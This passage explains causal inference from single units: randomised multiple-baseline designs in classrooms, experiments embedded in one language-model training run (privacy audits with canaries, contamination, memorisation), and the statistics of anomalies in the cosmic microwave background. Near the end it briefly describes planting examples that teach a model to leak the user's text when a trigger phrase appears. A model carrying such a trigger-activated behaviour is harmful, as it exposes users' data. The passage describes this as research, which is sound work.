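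This doesn't depend on anyone judging a graph by eye, but it can be badly wrong about causes. If the number of late pupils falls by one a day, from 10 on the first day to 1 on the tenth, a chart put up on day six will score a perfect 1.0 even if it has no effect. The What Works Clearinghouse handbook therefore also applies pairwise comparisons to the baseline, to check for a trend before the treatment.

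### Drawing the order at random

The randomisation test that suits SAMSON's months also works for staggered starts, and it doesn't require an estimate of r. Suppose the teacher had fixed the three start dates in advance and drawn lots to decide which recess came first, second and third. The 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders would be equally likely.

The test statistic is the drop in average lateness after the chart went up, summed over the three recesses. The actual order (noon, morning, afternoon) gives 6.7 + 5 + 5.7, or about 17.3. Recomputing the sum as if the chart had gone up in each of the other five orders gives totals between 9.5 and 13.5. The actual order gives the largest of the six totals, which would happen by chance one time in six, so the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17.

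Three baselines have six possible orders, so the smallest p-value this test can give is 1/6, or 0.17. Three baselines therefore cannot reach the customary threshold of 0.05, however large the change, although they are enough for the clearinghouse's top rating. Four baselines have 24 orders and a smallest p-value of 1/24, or 0.042.

A p-value of 0.17 seems weak for data this clean because the order test uses only whether the falls in lateness matched the order drawn. It does not use the difference in levels, with daily lateness averaging at least 6 in every week without the chart and at most 2 in every week with it. That difference is also evidence, but converting it into a probability requires an assumption about how much lateness normally varies from week to week.

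Researchers can make a smaller p-value possible by randomizing the start dates as well as the order. In *Remote delivery of culturally adapted prevent-teach-reinforce for families*, six parents learned to manage their child's challenging behaviour, in two groups of three families. Software randomly assigned each family a place in the order, then randomly chose one of two start sessions for that place (the sixth or seventh for the first family, for example). That gives 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 possible schedules for each group, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/48, or about 0.021. But the actual schedule can easily fail to rank first even when the treatment works, because schedules that differ by one session give nearly the same total.

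Statisticians disagree about whether correlated readings spoil this test too. *Power of a randomization test in a single case multiple baseline AB* sets out both sides. Critics say that readings a day apart are not exchangeable, and defenders reply that the correlation affects every rearrangement equally. The defenders have the stronger argument when researchers drew the schedule at random and the test considers only schedules that the draw could have produced, because the draw then guarantees the 1 in 6. Correlation can still make a real effect harder to detect. The critics are right about a test that shuffles individual days, or one applied to a study whose schedule was not drawn at random.

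### Starting when the data look right

In many studies, researchers watched the baseline until it looked steady, or until the child's behaviour seemed to need attention, and only then began the treatment. Behaviour that is unusually bad when treatment starts tends to improve anyway through regression to the mean, as happened when patients stopped statins in a bad month. Waiting for a steady baseline is a subtler mistake. Readings are sometimes steady by luck, so the researcher will underestimate how much the behaviour normally varies and may mistake an ordinary change after the start for an effect of the treatment.

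Assigning start dates at random takes the choice away from the researcher. The six families got theirs by lot before anyone had seen the data. *A multiple baseline trial of adapted prolonged exposure psychotherapy*, a plan for a trial in people with early psychosis, randomly assigns each patient a baseline of two, three or four weeks, so that the most distressed aren't chosen to start first. This works when everyone can safely wait a few weeks, but a teacher whose pupil is hurting other children can't promise to wait for an assigned date.

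### The studies nobody sees

Randomizing the schedule does not correct for studies that go unpublished. If a hundred teachers each introduced a useless chart at three recesses, one after another in random order, about 17 would find by chance that the order they used showed the largest apparent effect of the six possible orders. Readers who saw only those 17 reports would think the chart worked every time.

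*Evaluating the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (2026) argues that the habits of single-case research encourage this. Researchers may alter a procedure until it works, leave failures unreported, and publish data from the participants or phases with the clearest effects. *Self‐management interventions for reducing challenging behaviors among school‐age students* (2022) provides some evidence against this. It found no significant difference in effect sizes between journal articles and dissertations, which students usually have to write up whatever they find.

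That is mildly reassuring about the second habit. It has little bearing on the first, since doctoral students are as able as professors to adjust a procedure until it works. *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* (Tate, Perdices and colleagues, 2016) gives the field a reporting guideline, but it can't recover studies that nobody wrote up.

### When the treatment spreads

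The hardest problem for a multiple-baseline design is interference. Pupils who hurry back at noon to get on the chart may start to hurry back in the morning too. Morning lateness then falls before the chart covers it, and the graph looks the same as it would if the weather had improved and the chart had done nothing. This spread usually makes a good treatment look useless, which is a safer mistake than making a useless treatment look good.

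Choosing less closely related baselines reduces the spreading but weakens the comparison. Three children in different towns won't copy one another, but they also won't share a change of teacher or an outbreak of flu, so the two still waiting for treatment provide little evidence about what else was happening to the first. The design needs baselines that are all exposed to the same outside events but that the treatment can affect one at a time.

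A researcher who suspects spreading can add a reversal, and the clearinghouse's handbook includes a top-rated example of this combined design. If the teacher takes down the noon chart and lateness returns both at noon and in the morning, the chart probably affected both. Like any reversal, this works only if the behaviour returns to its old level once the treatment stops, and pupils who have got used to being on time may stay punctual.

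## Experiments inside one language-model training run

The teacher with the recess chart had one class, but she could treat its three recesses at different times. A training run offers far more units to treat separately, because a large model trains on millions of documents and a researcher can flip a coin to decide whether to include each one. The run happens only once, but the documents provide plenty of repetition if the question is how including a document affects the model's handling of that same document.

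### Guessing which examples went in

The clearest example comes from privacy. A model can memorise parts of its training data, such as a medical record, and someone who queries the model may then be able to tell that the record was in the training set. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on this. A training method satisfies it at level ε (epsilon) if, for any two training sets that differ by one example, no outcome is more than e^ε times as probable with one set as with the other. At ε = 0 the example makes no difference to the outcome. At ε = 1 the limit is a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is about 3,000. (The full definition also allows a small probability of breaking the limit, which the calculations below ignore.)

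Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping how far any one example can move the weights at each step, then adding random noise. They calculate ε, the bound on privacy loss, from the noise and the number of steps, but a mistake in the code can make the real ε much larger. Auditors traditionally check for this by training the model hundreds or thousands of times, with a marked example called a canary in some runs and not in others. They then guess for each run whether the canary was there, so each guess requires a whole training run.

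*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) gets all the guesses from a single run. The auditor prepares many canaries, perhaps a thousand, and flips a fair coin for each to decide whether it joins the ordinary training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary, for example by how well the model predicts it. The auditor guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, makes no guess about the ones in between, and checks the guesses against the coin flips.

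Before the auditor looks at the model, the odds that a given canary is in are 1 to 1. The finished model is evidence about that coin flip, and differential privacy limits the likelihood ratio of this evidence to e^ε. The odds after looking are therefore at most e^ε to 1, which means that

probability of a correct guess ≤ e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε)

The number of correct guesses then has a binomial upper bound, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a coin that lands heads with this probability.

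Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 75 right. If the highest success rate the training method allows were 75 per cent, e^ε would be 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, and ε would be ln 3, or about 1.1. But some of the 75 correct guesses may be luck. A success rate of 66.9 per cent would produce 75 or more correct guesses 5 per cent of the time, so the 95 per cent lower bound on ε is ln(0.669 ÷ 0.331), or about 0.7.

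The audit would be strong evidence against a claimed ε of 0.5, because the highest success rate at that level is 0.62, which would give 75 or more correct guesses only about one time in 200. It would be consistent with a claim of ε = 2 but wouldn't confirm it, because a better auditor might have guessed more of the coins correctly. The auditor must fix the number of guesses in advance, or correct for having tried several numbers.

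Auditors can treat 100 guesses about one model as 100 coin tosses, even though all the canaries helped to shape the same weights. The privacy limit covers any two training sets that differ by one example, so it applies to each canary whatever the coins decided about the others. The randomisation makes the bound valid even when the canaries affect one another.

### Sharper audits

The bound can still be much too low to be useful. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) notes that even careful tuning leaves it below the true value for a method that simply adds bell-curve noise. One reason is that a yes-or-no guess ignores how high a canary scores, so one that barely passes the threshold counts as much as one far above it.

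Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, use the scores themselves. Their auditor monitors the noisy updates during training, fits one bell curve to the scores of the included canaries and another to those of the excluded ones, and calculates ε from the two curves. They tested the method on a small image classifier with 5,000 canaries and a claimed ε of 8, then planted three errors in the training code, modelled on mistakes people have made in practice.

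| Training code | True ε | Lower bound, Steinke and colleagues | Lower bound, Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the real cap | 22.0 | 5.5 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many training steps as planned | 12.1 | 4.3 | 9.8 |
| Examples used twice as often as planned | 18.9 | 5.5 | 16.2 |

An audit exposes an error only if its lower bound on ε is above the claimed 8. The new method detected all three errors, while the original detected none, even when the true ε was 22. The improvement depends on the scores following bell curves, which they did closely in this experiment, and on access to the training process as well as the finished model.

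Another weakness is interference between canaries. If two canaries are alike, training on one improves the model's predictions of the other, whether or not the other is in the training data. The lower bound remains valid, but the auditor guesses less accurately, so the bound is lower. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, design canaries that strongly affect their own scores but hardly affect each other's. In another image classifier, the part of their method that keeps canaries dissimilar cut the measured interference about tenfold. The share of included canaries that the auditor could detect rose from 11 to 31 per cent, with 5 per cent of the excluded ones wrongly flagged. With ordinary images as canaries, the share was 5 per cent, no better than guessing. Even with the better canaries, audits that use only the finished model remain weaker with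 one run than with many.

### Ten experiments at once

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) applied the idea to language models and to questions beyond privacy. They retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter (weight) version of OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and code, from scratch on 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Ten experiments ran at the same time and together changed 1.8 per cent of the data. Bordt and Pawelczyk also trained models of three other sizes, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters, still far smaller than a frontier model.

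One experiment, on memorisation, was fully randomised. Bordt and Pawelczyk split a collection of written dialogues at random into 29 groups of 4,000 and held back about 35,000 more. The groups differed in what kind of odd string, if any, followed each dialogue, how long the string was, and whether the dialogue appeared 1, 4 or 16 times. Dialogues followed by rare tokens were the easiest to identify as training data. When the string was a single rare token, including the dialogue 16 times instead of once doubled the measured privacy risk.

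Another experiment tested contamination, in which test questions get into the training data and inflate a model's scores. The researchers inserted questions from seven standard tests, with their answers, and kept 10,000 similar questions out. Four appearances of a question raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and 144 raised it by 19 points. The researchers also inserted other questions early in the run and tracked the effect through the last five sevenths of training. Most of it faded, but at 144 appearances some lasted to the end.

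In that second set, an effect was still detectable for the questions that appeared least often, but not for those that appeared a moderate number of times. More appearances should produce a larger effect, but questions aren't exchangeable just because they belong to the same run, and Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups differed in some way from the start.

In the knowledge experiment, the researchers took four texts about invented subjects, such as a future government of Mars, from an existing dataset and had another model paraphrase each one 10,000 times. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability the model in training assigned to the correct answers to questions about the texts. It then added more paraphrases to the training data if that probability was below target and fewer if it was above. By the end, the model answered 25 per cent of the questions correctly,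 and paraphrases of each text had made up about 0.003 per cent of the training data. This gives only a rough estimate of how much exposure a fact needs, because the program adjusted the dose in response to the outcome, as a teacher might start a treatment when a pupil's behaviour gets worse.

Leaving a document out of the training data does not make it an untreated control if near copies remain, which complicates this kind of research. Bordt and Pawelczyk found 1,000 passages that the original OLMo model could complete word for word, and removed every exact copy before training their own model. The new model still completed 74.4 per cent of them. Many memorised passages were boilerplate, such as software licences, so near copies probably remained in the data.

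This comparison, unlike the one between groups of dialogues, needed a second model. The original OLMo model started from the same weights and was trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the experiments, so it showed what would have happened without them. In a mathematics experiment that used the same comparison, the model trained on a set of artificial problems, which made up 0.09 per cent of the data, solved 51.5 per cent of new five-step problems, while the original solved 5.8 per cent. A frontier developer who trains once has no second model, and can run only experiments whose comparison group is inside the run.

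The experiments did little harm to the model. It scored 55.15 per cent on 10,000 test questions that were not part of the experiments, and the original model scored 55.51 per cent.

### Did the experiments disturb one another?

Ten experiments in one training run are useful only if each would have given the same result alone. Five of the ten closely followed the methods of earlier studies, which had used separate training runs, and all five reproduced the earlier findings. This is reassuring, but Bordt and Pawelczyk looked for the same patterns rather than the same numbers, so they could have missed a modest amount of interference between experiments.

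They also tested directly for interference between the experiments. They trained a checkpoint of the original model for another 100 steps, with material from one experiment making up about 1 per cent of the data, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They did this for each experiment separately, and once with material from all of them together. If the experiments are independent, the material for the contamination experiment, for example, should change the contamination result but not the mathematics result.

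To check that this procedure could detect interference, the researchers applied it to ten standard tests that probably overlap. It detected that training on the answers to an easy science test raised the score on a harder one by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant interference among their own experiments, and the result was similar with OLMo models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The procedure could not cover the experiment with the removed passages, because a checkpoint that has already memorised a software licence won't forget it when the licence is missing for only 100 steps. The same weakness affects any interaction that builds up slowly over the full run of 100,000 steps.

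### Comparisons that nobody planned

Researchers who don't control a training run can sometimes find a natural experiment in it, a comparison that circumstances have set up almost as well as random assignment would. König and colleagues describe two such experiments from a group led by Pietro Lesci.

*Causal estimation of memorisation profiles* (2024) concerns how much training on a document improves the model's predictions of it. The obvious comparison is with documents that the developer kept out for testing, but the two sets may differ. For instance, the developer may have removed duplicates from one more thoroughly than from the other. Lesci and colleagues therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels:

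effect = change for trained documents − change for untrained documents

Suppose, using invented figures, that the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts a text) falls from 3.0 to 2.6 on a batch of documents when it trains on them, and from 3.2 to 3.0 over the same steps on documents it never trains on. Loss on the trained documents ends 0.4 lower than on the others, but it started 0.2 lower, so the estimated effect of training on them is −0.4 − (−0.2) = −0.2.

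The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the batch, both groups would have improved by the same amount. If the batch was mostly computer code, and other documents were improving the model's grasp of code at that point, the method would count that general improvement as memorisation. Earlier checkpoints can show whether the two groups had been improving at the same rate until then, but not whether they would have continued to do so.

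The units in the second study, *Causal estimation of tokenisation bias* (2025), are pieces of words. Before training, a developer fixes a vocabulary of tokens. A common string of letters gets its own token, while a rarer one is built from several shorter tokens. Lesci and colleagues wanted to know whether having its own token changes the probability the model gives a string. They couldn't simply compare strings with and without their own tokens, because those with tokens are more common in the data, which would itself affect the model's predictions.

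Researchers estimate how giving a string its own token affects a model's predictions by comparing strings on either side of the vocabulary cutoff. If a vocabulary has room for 50,000 entries, the string ranked 49,990th gets a token and the one ranked 50,010th doesn't, although the two are almost equally common and the size of the vocabulary is an arbitrary choice. A sudden jump in the model's predictions at the cutoff is therefore evidence that the token has an effect. This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that without the token the predictions would change smoothly across the cutoff. The estimate applies to strings near the cutoff. The effect might be quite different for very common strings, because there are no similarly common strings without tokens to compare them with.

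### What the difference between documents measures

König and colleagues, including Bordt and Pawelczyk, write that interference between documents has received little discussion in this field. Training on each document changes the weights the model uses to process all the others, so strictly speaking, the documents all affect one another.

This can mislead even when the randomisation is perfect. In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 similar chemistry questions and adds a random 500 to the training data. The trained model answers 60 per cent of the included questions correctly and 50 per cent of the excluded ones. Without any of these questions in training, it would have answered 40 per cent of each group correctly.

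The comparison within the run gives an effect of 10 percentage points, which is a fair estimate of how much including a question improves accuracy on it when half of the others are already included. But adding the set raised accuracy on the included questions by 20 points, from a baseline of 40 per cent that can't be measured within the run. As with the pupils who began hurrying back from every recess, the treatment also affected the comparison group, so its effect looked smaller than it was. Interference can also exaggerate an effect, for instance if training on the included questions made the model worse at the excluded ones.

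An average over documents is also a poor guide to any one of them. If training raises the chance of word-for-word recall by 2 percentage points on average, it may have had a tiny effect on every document, or the model may have memorised 20 documents in 1,000 completely and the rest not at all. The second possibility would matter a great deal to the people described in those 20. König and colleagues point out that some canaries do allow estimates for single items, because the control value can be derived mathematically. If a researcher adds a known pattern of random noise to an example, the expected match between the model and a pattern it never trained on is exactly zero. Ordinary documents have no such control. Influence functions approximate the effect of removing one document, but they rely on assumptions that fail for frontier models.

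Adding canaries makes an estimate more precise but also changes the model being studied. König and colleagues report that Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski's canaries lowered accuracy by up to 5 per cent, while noise patterns had a negligible effect.

The 116,000 dialogues in the memorisation experiment all went into a single run at each model size, so they can't show whether a different seed would give the same result. Adding more documents to the same run wouldn't help, just as measuring more than 48 cells from one mouse wouldn't show how much mice differ.

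### Treatments that a run can and can't divide

Each of these experiments needs a treatment that a researcher can give to one item and withhold from another, and an outcome specific to that item. Including a document meets both conditions, as does changing its wording, how many times it appears, or when in the run the model trains on it. Bordt and Pawelczyk expect their approach to work best when a small change in the data has a large effect on the outcome. They warn against experiments that replace much of the data, and against running two experiments that target similar behaviour in the same run.

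The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, is the same for every document in a batch. A developer could alternate between two rates during a run, but the effects of each would carry into the next phase, so the weights would never return to a baseline. The model's design can't be varied even in this way, because a run has only one.

Randomizing rewards across tasks in a reinforcement learning run may reveal very little about what the overall reward design does, because a reward given on some tasks can change behaviour on the others. Suppose a developer chose half of the practice tasks at random and gave a bonus for short answers on those alone. The model would probably start to give shorter answers on the other half too. The difference between the halves could then be close to zero even though the bonus had changed the model's behaviour on both.

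For a general disposition, such as a tendency to flatter users, an experiment inside one run has no untreated outcome for comparison. A developer can measure flattery in thousands of conversations, but all the measurements come from one model, and the treatment applied to the whole model. One way around this is to tie a behaviour to a particular phrase. In one of their ten experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk planted examples that taught the model to repeat the user's text when a phrase appeared, and the model leaked much more of that text with the phrase than without it. A researcher could plant several behaviours with separate phrases and compare them within one run. But a disposition is how the model behaves without a special phrase, and each run produces only one example of that.

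## Anomalies in the cosmic microwave background

Cosmologists can't flip a coin to decide what goes into the universe, so they compare the real one with simulated ones.

The cosmic microwave background (CMB) is faint radiation that reaches us from every direction. It dates from about 370,000 years after the Big Bang, when the first atoms formed and light could travel freely. Its temperature is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and almost the same everywhere. Three satellites, COBE, WMAP and Planck, have mapped the small differences. *CMB anomalies after Planck* (Schwarz, Copi and colleagues, 2015) reports that they are about 20 millionths of a degree at COBE's resolution.

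According to the standard model of cosmology, these differences began as random fluctuations in the very early universe. The model predicts how strong the warm and cool patches should be at each size, and that no direction is special, but it doesn't predict where the patches will be. An anomaly is a feature of the real sky that would be rare among skies produced by this model.

### Why large patterns are weak evidence

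Cosmologists break the map into patterns of different sizes, as one can break a sound into pure tones. The multipole, l, labels the size, and the patches in a pattern are about 180 ÷ l degrees across. At l = 2, called the quadrupole, the patches span about 90 degrees, and at l = 1000 they are about a third as wide as the full moon. The power spectrum is a graph of the average squared strength of the patterns at each multipole.

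Each multipole has 2l + 1 independent patterns, called modes, so there are 5 at l = 2 and 2,001 at l = 1000. In the standard model, the strength of each mode is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, and all the modes at one multipole share the same curve. The model predicts the variance of that curve, and cosmologists estimate it by averaging the squares of the 2l + 1 draws. Measured in units of the true variance, each square has a variance of 2, so the average has a variance of 2 ÷ (2l + 1). Therefore

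relative error = √(2 ÷ (2l + 1))

Cosmic variance, the uncertainty that comes from having only one sky to observe, is 63 per cent of the expected power at l = 2 and 3 per cent at l = 1000. A better telescope can't reduce it, because one sky has only five quadrupole (l = 2) modes.

The modes therefore act as repeats within a single sky, with many at small angles (high l) and few at large ones (low l). Of the roughly 2.25 million modes up to l = 1500, about the range that Planck measured well, only 117 are at l = 10 or below. Scott (2018), in *The Standard Model of Cosmology*, calculates that Planck's power spectra amount to a detection of about 900 sigma (standard deviations), and a model with only six or seven adjustable numbers fits them. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small angles, but most of the well-known anomalies are at large angles.

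Treating the modes as repeats also requires them to be exchangeable. If the universe had a special direction, modes with different orientations would not all follow the same bell curve. Several of the anomalies seem to point to such a direction.

### Ranking the sky against simulated skies

Researchers judge whether a feature is unusual by simulating many skies from the standard cosmological model, calculating the same statistic for each, and finding where the real sky ranks among them. Climate scientists use simulated histories in a similar way to distinguish a trend from chance variation.

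Ade, Aghanim and colleagues (2015), in *Planck 2015 results. XVI. Isotropy and statistics of the CMB*, typically compared the real sky with 1,000 simulated skies. They added the instrument's noise and other known effects to each simulation, then processed it as they had the real sky. One statistic they compared was the variance of a map blurred to keep only the large patches. They masked the parts of the sky where emission from the Milky Way obscures the background. When the mask left 58 per cent of the sky, 0.5 per cent of the simulations had a lower variance than the real sky. That figure fell to 0.1 per cent with a larger mask that left 48 per cent of the sky, and rose to 0.4 per cent with a still larger one that left 40 per cent.

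The Milky Way is unlikely to have caused the low variance, because the variance fell when the researchers removed the areas nearest to the galaxy. Bunn (2010), in *Large-Angle Anomalies in the Microwave Background*, adds that any unrelated source of radiation tends to increase the variation across the sky, so contamination makes a low value harder to explain.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is imprecise. If the true rate were 4 in 1,000, a set of 1,000 simulations would still produce at most one such case about 9 per cent of the time. The figure is also the most striking of the results from three masks, so quoting it alone exaggerates the anomaly.

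The researchers had a similar choice over how much to blur the map, and the variance looked most unusual when they blurred it most. To correct for this choice, they found the amount of blurring that made each simulated sky's variance look most unusual, and compared the real sky's most unusual result with those. This raised the p-value from 0.5 per cent to about 1 per cent.

### Counting the other places an anomaly could have appeared

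The look-elsewhere effect is the overstatement of an anomaly's significance when researchers ignore the many other places it could have appeared. If N independent tests each have a probability p of giving a result this extreme by chance, then

probability of at least one such result = 1 − (1 − p)^N

An anomaly with a p-value of 0.002 is weaker evidence than it seems if many other anomalies could have turned up. If there were 50 equally striking possibilities, the probability of finding at least one by chance would be 1 − 0.998^50, or about 0.095. The same arithmetic applies when someone gives a new AI model dozens of tests and reports the oddest score.

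The formula overcorrects when tests overlap, since 50 versions of nearly the same test give far fewer than 50 independent chances of a false positive. Simulation avoids that problem, as it did with the blurring, provided the researchers can list the tests. That was easy in SAMSON, which had 60 patients. It isn't possible for most CMB anomalies, because someone noticed something odd in the map and then invented a statistic to measure it.

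Knight and Knox (2017) point out in *The low level of correlation observed in the CMB sky* that simulating that process properly would require simulating the analyst as well. Each simulated sky would need a simulated cosmologist to look it over and devise a statistic for whatever seemed strangest. Nobody knows how to do this, so N is unknown.

Bunn uses a simulated map, whose only anomalies are due to chance, to show how easily this goes wrong. The map had unusually many extreme warm areas. Its two hottest spots were almost exactly opposite each other on the sky, which happens in fewer than 1 per cent of maps. A cosmologist who found this in the real sky might well look for a cause.

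### The missing correlation

The temperatures of points more than 60 degrees apart on the sky are almost uncorrelated, whereas in most simulated skies they are noticeably correlated. The correlation function C(θ) measures this. It is the product of two points' departures from the average temperature, averaged over all pairs of points separated by an angle θ.

WMAP's scientists devised a statistic called S½ in 2003, after they had seen the maps from COBE and WMAP. It adds up the squared correlation at large angles:

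S½ = ∫ C(θ)² d(cos θ), for angles from 60° to 180°

Knight and Knox compared the real sky's S½ with that of 100,000 simulated skies, and only 0.7 per cent had a lower value. They then tested how much of this came from another known oddity, the weak quadrupole. The real sky's quadrupole is only about 16 per cent as strong as the model's average. This isn't very surprising, because the quadrupole has just five modes, and 3.9 per cent of simulated skies have a weaker one. Among simulations whose quadrupole was between 10 and 20 per cent of the average, 8.2 per cent had a lower S½ than the real sky.

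They also tested the choice of 60 degrees. For every sky, real or simulated, they searched for the cut-off that made the lack of correlation look most extreme. The best cut-off for the real sky was about 68 degrees. Here are the results with each correction and with both:

| Simulated skies used | Cut-off fixed at 60° | Best cut-off for each sky |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Only those with a similarly weak quadrupole | 8.2% | 22% |

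The search for a cut-off covers only some of the choices open to WMAP's scientists, who could also have used a different power of the correlation or measured something other than correlation. Knight and Knox therefore suspect that 2.9 per cent is still too low. They argue that the weak quadrupole and the missing correlation can't count as two independent pieces of evidence, though they don't claim that everyone must allow for the quadrupole.

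Schwarz and colleagues object that the search over cut-offs addresses a different question, and that a weak quadrupole can't explain everything, because in the real sky the contributions from multipoles 2 to 5 cancel those from higher multipoles, which the standard model gives no reason to expect. This is compatible with the 8.2 per cent figure. A weak quadrupole makes such a cancellation much more likely to look complete, but most skies with a weak quadrupole still have more correlation than ours.

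### The Cold Spot

The Cold Spot is an unusually large cold region in the southern sky. The probability of a spot of exactly this size and shape in this place is close to zero, but the same is true of any spot. Scott first allows it to be anywhere, which gives a probability of about 0.1 per cent. That figure depends on the filter, a mathematical template that picks out spots of a certain size and profile. The Cold Spot stands out with a template about 5 degrees in scale surrounded by a ring of the opposite sign, but isn't very extreme with a simple bell-shaped one. A fair calculation would include the other templates and sizes someone might have tried. It would also include hot spots, which several papers left out, and perhaps conspicuous pairs or triangles of spots.

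A theory of what made the spot can replace some of this guesswork. One candidate is a texture, a localised defect left over from the early universe that would leave a hot or cold spot in the CMB. Peiris (2014), in *Considerations in the Interpretation of Cosmological Anomalies*, describes how Cruz and colleagues compared a texture with a chance fluctuation in 2007 and concluded that the Cold Spot was probably caused by a texture. But they placed their model texture exactly where the Cold Spot was, although the theory allows textures anywhere on the sky and allows them to make hot spots as well as cold ones.

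Suppose, with invented numbers, that a texture of the right sign in the right place makes the data 1,000 times more probable than chance does, and that the theory allows 200 places and two signs, giving 400 equally likely possibilities. If the other 399 fit badly enough to add almost nothing, the likelihood ratio for the theory as a whole is 1,000 ÷ 400, or 2.5. The ratio would be 1,000 only if the theory had specified that possibility in advance. When Feeney and colleagues accounted for all the possibilities in 2012 and 2013, the data no longer favoured adding textures to the standard model.

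The missing correlation has no comparable theory, so Pontzen and Peiris constructed one to fit it in 2010. They used a computer to search a broad class of models with special directions for the one that made the low S½ most probable without changing the power spectrum. It improved on the standard model by a factor of about e^5, or 150, but had about 6,900 adjustable parameters, compared with the standard model's eight. No model in that class can do better on this statistic, and a realistic one would do worse because nobody would have tuned it to fit the observed value. They found this unpersuasive, though Peiris accepts that a more speculative scientist might keep looking for a simpler theory with the same effect.

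### Patterns in the digits of pi

*Pi in the Sky* (Frolop and Scott, 2016), an April Fool's paper, reports that the digits of pi have anomalies like those of the CMB. Its counterpart to the Cold Spot is a run of six nines that begins at the 762nd decimal place. There are 756 places for such a run within the first 762 digits, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of holding six nines, so the probability of finding one there is about 0.00076.

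Scott later explained what is wrong with that figure. The run could have been of any digit, which raises the probability to 0.0076. Five nines even earlier, or four nines earlier still, would have been as striking. Allowing for these possibilities raises the probability to about 10 per cent, without counting other sequences people would have noticed, such as 123456.

Frolop and Scott found many more such patterns in the digits of pi. The first 100 digits are too evenly spread among the ten numerals (p = 0.012), and 61 per cent of the first 164 binary digits are zeros (p = 0.003). Multiplying these two probabilities by the 0.00076 for the six nines, as if the three were independent, gives about 3 in 100 million. No physical process could have put these patterns there, so the low probabilities must be a result of searching for patterns.

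The parody shows that searching can produce impressive p-values from digits with nothing unusual behind them. It is weaker evidence about the CMB, because the parody's search had no limit and nobody knows how hard cosmologists searched.

### Four anomalies at once

The best case for taking the anomalies seriously is that there are several of them. Jones, Copi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Evidence Against a Statistically Isotropic Universe*, a paper that first appeared in 2023, chose four:

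- the missing correlation at large angles
- an excess of strength at odd multipoles over even ones
- low variance in the northern half of the sky, measured from the plane of Earth's orbit
- an alignment between the patterns at l = 2 and l = 3

Most pairs of the four anomalies are nearly independent, whereas effects of a single fluke would usually occur together. The exception is the missing correlation and the low northern variance, which overlap considerably. Jones and colleagues generated 100 million simulated skies and counted those at least as extreme as the real one on all four anomalies. The counts were 0, 1, 3 and 18 for the four versions of Planck's map, each of which uses a different method to remove the Milky Way's emission. A probability of 3 in 100 million corresponds to more than 5 sigma, the level particle physicists customarily require before claiming a discovery.

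Jones and colleagues accept some penalty for looking elsewhere, but not an unlimited one. A critic can always invent more statistics that someone might have tried, and with enough of them no discovery would ever count. They also argue that anomalies they left out, such as alignments at higher multipoles, should strengthen the case. To avoid being suspected of picking the best examples, they used the same four statistics as an earlier study.

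Scott had already answered the charge of excessive scepticism. He agrees that critics must be reasonable about which other tests to count, but says a 5-sigma effect would survive a reasonable correction, while effects of 2 or 3 sigma usually don't. The new result would meet that standard if its significance really is 5 sigma.

There is good reason to doubt that. A sky exactly in the middle of the range on four independent statistics has a joint probability of 1/16, although nothing about it is unusual. So we need to know how often an ordinary sky would have a joint probability as low as 3 in 100 million. The answer depends on how many statistics the four came from. If all the candidates are independent and someone keeps the four most extreme, the approximate chances are:

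| Number of candidate statistics | Chance of a joint probability this low |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 100 |
| 50 | 1 in 10 |

The result would be hard to explain as luck if there were only four candidate statistics, but unremarkable if there were 50. The true number is more than four, because the earlier study chose these statistics from anomalies that people had already noticed, and Ade and colleagues also ran many tests that found nothing odd. How much more is a matter of judgement. The simulations rule out a single fluke counted four times, but the anomalies could still be several flukes that stood out from a long list.

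### Testing on fresh data

WMAP found many of these anomalies and Planck confirmed them. The two satellites had different instruments and noise, so a fault in either one is an unlikely explanation. But both measured the same sky, so their agreement doesn't help rule out a chance pattern in it, which would appear in both maps.

A real test needs data that nobody used to find the anomaly, and a statistic fixed before anyone sees those data. The number of tests, N, is then 1, so the p-value needs no correction for multiple tests. Scott adds that a 3-sigma result would be convincing if a simple theory had predicted it.

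Researchers can sometimes test an anomaly on data from the same sky that they didn't use to find it. One hemisphere has stronger variations than the other, which was first noticed in large patterns. Hansen and colleagues then divided the WMAP map into separate ranges of multipoles and found the direction of greatest imbalance in each. In the standard model these directions should be unrelated, but they were close together. Bunn considers this strong evidence that the imbalance is present in the data. He doesn't conclude that its cause is cosmic, because the shared direction is near the pole of Earth's orbit, which suggests a local cause, such as the way WMAP scanned the sky.

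The obvious source of new data on the missing correlation is the light's polarisation, the direction in which its waves vibrate. Bunn calculates that under the standard model, a sky with a very low S½ in temperature is hardly more likely than any other to have a low S½ in polarisation. A low S½ in polarisation would therefore be nearly independent evidence. Planck's 2015 polarisation maps couldn't provide it, because the team had filtered out the largest patterns to remove instrument errors. Jones and colleagues cite a later analysis that found unusually little correlation in polarisation, but they left it out of their joint calculation.

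Finding normal polarisation would be weaker evidence, because a cosmic cause could affect the temperature map and leave little trace in the polarisation. Much of the large-scale polarisation arose when the light scattered again, long after the first atoms formed, so it reflects smaller and nearer regions than the temperature map does.

Bunn's most ambitious suggestion is to measure the polarisation of CMB light scattered by hot gas in distant galaxy clusters. This polarisation depends on the quadrupole as seen from each cluster, so measuring many clusters would give some information about the skies of observers elsewhere in the universe. Those skies would supply large-scale modes that no map of our own sky contains, though they would not be full replicates because they overlap with ours.

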